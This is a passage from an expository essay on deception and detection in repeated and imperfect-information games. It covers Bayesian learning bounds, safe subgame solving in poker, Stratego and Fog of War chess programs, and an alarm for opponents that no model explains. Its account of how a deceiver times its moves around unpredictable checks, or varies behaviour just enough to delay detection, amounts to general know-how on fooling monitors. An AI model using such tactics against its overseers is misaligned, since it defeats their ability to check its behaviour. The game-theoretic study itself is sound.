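The bound gives no limit if $w$, the weight of the deceiver's whole plan including any later changes, is zero. Suppose the attacker goes right twice, left once, and then right every night. On the third night the guard has just switched to the right-hand road, so the attacker wins again. That trip to the left also rules out "always right", which leaves only one policy on the guard's list. The guard goes back to the left-hand road and stays there, and the attacker wins every night.

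A longer list would have prevented this while requiring little extra evidence. With a million equally weighted plans, the limit rises only from 4.6 to 13.8 units. The observer in Karabag and colleagues' model has a single policy on its list, so no amount of evidence can change its belief about the policy.

The bound also sets no time limit if the observations don't distinguish the true policy from the others. The guard who buys the hour sensor predicts the hours correctly every night, so the false belief about the road can last forever. A noisy sensor falls between these cases. If the guard has only the 80% road sensor and no morning report, each night provides about 0.64 units of evidence instead of 2.3. It then takes about seven nights, instead of two, to bring the two policies to even odds.

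Some games end before the evidence can accumulate. In Karabag and colleagues' line defence game, the attacker needs only about 11 stages to reach the top row.

The bound also limits the deceiver's profit in a long repeated game. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the observer sees every move and best-responds to its prediction. A standard inequality relating relative entropy to differences in probability shows that the observer loses at most $\sqrt{8T\ln(1/w)}$ over $T$ rounds, compared with best-responding to the true policy. For $w = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, this limit is 607 points, or 0.06 per round. No-regret learners have a similar limit on their losses, and they don't need a list of candidate policies that includes the true one.

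### False beliefs that play never tests

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied what happens when both players of a repeated game learn this way. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's policy, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays the best reply to them. If each player's beliefs give some weight to the other's actual policy, both eventually predict the course of play almost perfectly, and play comes close to an equilibrium.

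That condition is hard to meet when the opponent is a deceiver, who designs a policy around the observer's beliefs. John Nachbar later showed that it is hard to meet even without deception. In many repeated games, if both players consider similar and sufficiently broad ranges of policies, a player's best reply to its own beliefs can fall outside the range the other player considers.

Kalai and Lehrer's players also learn only about what actually happens. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, also in 1993, defined a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player best-responds to beliefs that agree with everything the player observes but can be wrong about what the player never observes. The guard with the hour sensor and the attacker who always goes right fit this definition if the guard never learns the results. The guard's beliefs agree with the hours it observes, and neither player sees a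 reason to change.

In a zero-sum game, an observer who sees its own payoffs has some protection from this trap. Let $v$ be the security value of the game with the sensors the observer actually has. An observer who best-responds to a belief always expects at least $v$, because its safe policy would earn that much against any opponent. If a deceiver holds the observer's average payoff below $v$ for long, the observer can tell that something is wrong because it is earning less than it expected. The guard with the hour sensor would soon discover its error even from a weekly report of the results.

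### Solving the game with the hidden information left in

The observer's most thorough defence is to compute an equilibrium of the game it actually faces. This game has one-sided partial observation, meaning that only the observer's view is limited, so the deceiver knows which sensors are off. The deceiver's equilibrium policy therefore includes moves that benefit the deceiver only when they are unobserved, and an observer who assumes the deceiver follows this policy will expect such moves.

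If the observer fixes a policy in one of these games, the deceiver's best reply gives the observer one payoff for each starting state. The observer's expected payoff is the average of these, weighted by its belief about the starting state, so each policy is a straight line on a graph of payoff against belief. The value of the game follows the highest line at each point, so it is convex, and the observer typically does worst at some intermediate belief. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* describes an algorithm that tightens upper and lower bounds on this curve until the gap is as small as the user wants. Its test problems include patrolling and pursuit.

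The main difficulty is computation. Brown and Sandholm (2017) put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at $10^{161}$ decision points in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, far too many to solve directly, even though each player has only 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, players can arrange their hidden pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways.

A safe policy can also give up profit, as the cautious guard at the fork does when the attacker really goes left nine times in ten.

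### Looking where nothing should happen

The guard can defend against deception at a smaller loss by occasionally checking for unexpected moves. The guard buys the road sensor instead of the hour sensor on a random share $c$ of nights. If the guard is right about the attacker, each check lowers the guard's chance of winning that night from 90% to 50%. If the attacker always goes right and the guard initially gave that policy a weight of 1%, two checks are enough to make the right-hand road look more likely.

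| Share of nights with a check | Average cost per night if the guard was right | Average nights until the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 20 |
| 2% | 0.008 | 100 |

The checks have to be unpredictable. If the guard checks every tenth night and the attacker knows this, the attacker can go left on those nights and right on the other nine. The checks would then strengthen the guard's false belief.

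One check can be enough if the deceiver can't reverse its choice, as in the left-right game. At the fork, the attacker chooses again every night, so the guard has to keep checking.

### Not assuming how the opponent got here

Poker programs face the observer's problem in the middle of every hand. They usually prepare by solving a simplified version of the whole game, which produces a policy called a blueprint. During play, they can solve the rest of the hand again in more detail. This requires working out which cards the opponent might hold, and the obvious method is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far.

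Brown and Sandholm use a game called Coin Toss to show why this is dangerous. Only player 1 sees how a fair coin landed. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns 0.5 if it is heads and loses 0.5 if tails. Otherwise player 1 plays on and player 2 guesses the side. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if wrong.

Player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing on is then worth 0.5 to player 1 with heads and −0.5 with tails, the same as selling, so player 1 averages zero. If the two selling prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time. The best guess therefore depends on what player 1 could have earned by selling instead of playing on.

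Now suppose the blueprint is poor. In it, player 1 plays on with three quarters of heads and half of tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives player 1 a win of 1. When player 1 plays on, a player 2 who trusts the blueprint calculates

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{plays on}) = \frac{3/4}{3/4+1/2} = 0.6$$

and always guesses heads. Player 1 can respond by selling every heads and playing on with every tails, for an average of $\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(1) = 0.75$. Against the original blueprint, player 1 could have averaged only 0.5. More careful calculation has made player 2 easier to exploit, because it started from a false presumption.

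Safe subgame solving does not make this presumption. Player 2 first calculates what player 1 could earn by playing on against the blueprint, which is 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. Player 2 then looks for a new guessing strategy that gives player 1 no more than that in either case. If player 2 guesses heads with probability $h$ and never forfeits, playing on earns player 1 $1-2h$ with heads and $2h-1$ with tails. Any $h$ between 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore safe, regardless of when player 1 chooses to play on. A method called Maxmargin uses the middle of this range, $h = 5/8$, which improves on the blueprint by the same amount in both cases.

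Brown and Sandholm's own method, Reach subgame solving, also accounts for what player 1 gave up by not selling the coin. With heads, player 1 could have sold it for 0.5, so player 2 can let player 1 earn up to 0.5 by playing on without making that better than selling. This widens the safe range to include the ideal value, $h = 1/4$.

| Player 2's policy | Guesses heads | Most player 1 can average |
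|---|---|---|
| trusts the blueprint's account of player 1 | 100% | 0.75 |
| follows the blueprint | 50% | 0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| optimal | 25% | 0 |

In real poker, trusting the blueprint often works well and sometimes fails badly. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game a perfect opponent could win. The table gives it in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, for two simplified poker games:

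| Method | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint alone | 9.1 | 41.4 |
| solve again, trusting the blueprint | 0.6 | 396.8 |
| solve again safely, with Reach | 4.1 | 18.8 |
| Reach with estimated values | 1.7 | 8.8 |

Trusting the blueprint gave the best result in the smaller game and by far the worst in the larger one. The last method replaces the guaranteed limits with estimates of what player 1 would earn if both sides played well. This removes the strict guarantee, but the method did better than the safe method in both games.

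### Bets the program did not expect

An opponent can also exploit a poker program by choosing a bet size missing from its blueprint, which includes only a few. Programs used to treat such a bet as a similar one from the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm tested this approach with a program that had prepared for bets of half the pot and the full pot, but not three quarters. A perfect opponent who could use the missing size would have won 1.465 big blinds per hand. When the program instead re-solved the rest of the hand after each unexpected bet, the figure fell to 0.119.

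Their program Libratus used this method against four leading professionals in January 2017. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands.

### Stratego and Fog of War chess

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a more recent program for Stratego that does presume a policy for its opponent. A neural network trained on the program's games against itself predicts the opponent's hidden pieces as if the opponent were another copy of Ataraxos. The program then plays out each possible move many times, using its own policy for both sides.

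This differs from trusting a poor blueprint in two ways. Ataraxos learned its policy by playing with the pieces hidden, so the policy already accounts for bluffing. The calculation during play also makes only a limited adjustment to that policy, with a penalty for moving too far from it.

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. These results are good evidence that people find Ataraxos hard to exploit, but 20 games are too few to search for the best possible reply to its policy.

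Fog of War chess hides every square that a player's own pieces can't move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game and assumes much less about the past. Obscuro lists every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred of them with equal probability, whether or not a sensible opponent would have reached them. It then uses a version of the safe method to solve a small game built from the sample.

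Even so, Obscuro doesn't have a full guarantee. To save time, it leaves out positions that are likely to matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows, and some of these may be relevant. It also limits its unpredictability by choosing at random among at most three moves, and only when it calculates that this is safe. In a test match, it scored 70% against a version of itself that randomised more freely.

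Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to 4, although he had a night to study the first ten games. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that it might play even better if it sampled positions from a model of the opponent. That would bring back some of the risk that uniform sampling avoids.

### An alarm for behaviour that no model explains

An observer can also keep its presumptions but test whether they still fit. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, built such an alarm for players who, like level-k types, can't model an opponent who reasons further than they do. The observer runs two tests against each type of opponent it knows:

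- Are the opponent's moves typical of that type?
- Is the observer's total payoff about what that type would produce?

If an opponent fails either test for a type, the observer rules that type out permanently. Once no types are left, the observer concludes that it can't model its opponent and switches to a fallback policy. In a zero-sum game, the fallback is the policy with the best worst case.

The first test can detect patterns that Bayes' rule misses. Alon and colleagues' main example is a game that isn't zero-sum, in which a sender repeatedly offers to share some money and a receiver accepts or refuses. Some senders make random offers, so refusing them achieves nothing. A deceptive sender opens with a generous offer to look random, then makes low ones. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so the low offers never count as evidence that the sender isn't random.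 But a sequence that repeats the same few offers is easier to compress than most random sequences, so the observer compresses the offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and compares the result with 200 simulated sequences.

In one setting, the alarm cut the ratio of the sender's total payoff to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceiver knew how the tests worked, so it varied its offers just enough to delay detection. The alarm also went off against senders that really were random. With the loosest settings, it reduced the receiver's average payoff against them from 0.5 to about 0.4. With strict settings, a false alarm was almost certain within 12 rounds.

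A false alarm can cost less in a zero-sum game, because the observer still earns the security value. Suppose the guard at the fork is unsure whether the attacker goes left nine times in ten or always goes right. Always going left earns the guard 0.8 in the first case and −1 in the second, while following the sensor earns 0.6 in both. With probability $p$ for the second case, trusting the prediction is better only if

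$$0.8(1-p) - p > 0.6, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < \tfrac19.$$

The guard should therefore stop trusting the prediction well before a deviation becomes the likelier explanation.

### Deceiving the deceiver

Alon and colleagues also tested the alarm in a zero-sum game with the same pair of payoff matrices as Renault's example of partial disclosure. The players choose rows and columns for 12 rounds and learn their payoffs only at the end. The column player never knows which matrix is in use, but the row player does in the cases below.

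A simple row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. In state $a$, top then averages 2 and bottom 2/3, so this row player chooses top, which reveals the state. The column player replies with the middle column, and neither player gains. A deceptive row player starts with bottom instead. The column player concludes that the state is $b$ and chooses the left column, which would be right in state $b$ but loses 4 in state $a$. In the simulations, the gap between the players' payoffs averaged 7 points, close to the maximum of 8 per round.

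A column player who expects this trick can exploit it. When it sees bottom, it infers state $a$ and chooses the right column, so the deceiver loses 2. The deceiver can't model an opponent who sees through the trick, so it treats these replies as random mistakes and keeps using the trick.

| Row player | Column player | Row player's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| simple | believes the moves | about 0 |
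| deceptive | believes the moves | about 3.5 |
| deceptive | expects the trick | about −2 |
| deceptive, after its alarm goes off | expects the trick | about 0 |

In this experiment, the alarm protected the deceiver, not its original victim. The column player's replies were so unusual that they set off the alarm, and the row player fell back on its safest row. In state $a$ that row is top, which a simple player would also choose.

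The original victim could also have protected itself. A column player who ignores the row player's moves and tosses a coin between left and middle loses 2 per round in either state, compared with about 3.5 for one who believes the moves. In a long game, tracking a running average for each state would reduce the loss to 1.

Deception can also backfire against a warier opponent, even one that doesn't deceive in return. In *When Can the Defender Effectively Deceive Attackers in Security Games?*, Nguyen and Xu study a defender who can make patrols look slightly heavier or lighter than they are. The defender gains most against an attacker who believes what they see and less against one who prepares for the worst case. If the attacker reasons all the way to equilibrium, the defender would do better without the ability to deceive.

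The defender is worse off because the attacker no longer trusts the visible patrols. Without deception, the defender could influence where the attacker goes by publicly committing to a patrol plan. But in a zero-sum game, announcing a policy first gives no advantage over choosing at the same time, so the defender has no advantage to lose. A deceiver in such a game takes a risk only when it departs from equilibrium.

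Some deviations from the presumed policy don't leave equilibrium at all. In the fork game with the 80% sensor, the attacker can go right anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, and a guard who knows the exact figure still can't do better than follow the sensor. The table gives the attacker's average payoff:

| Attacker goes right | Guard trusts the old prediction | Guard follows the sensor | Guard knows the attacker's policy |
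|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 1 | −0.6 | −1 |

Going right 80% of the time gives the attacker most of the possible gain with no added risk. Always going right gains another 0.4 against a guard who trusts the old prediction, but loses another 0.4 against one who has foreseen the change. If the guard must be one or the other, always going right is better on average only when the guard is less than 50% likely to have foreseen the change.
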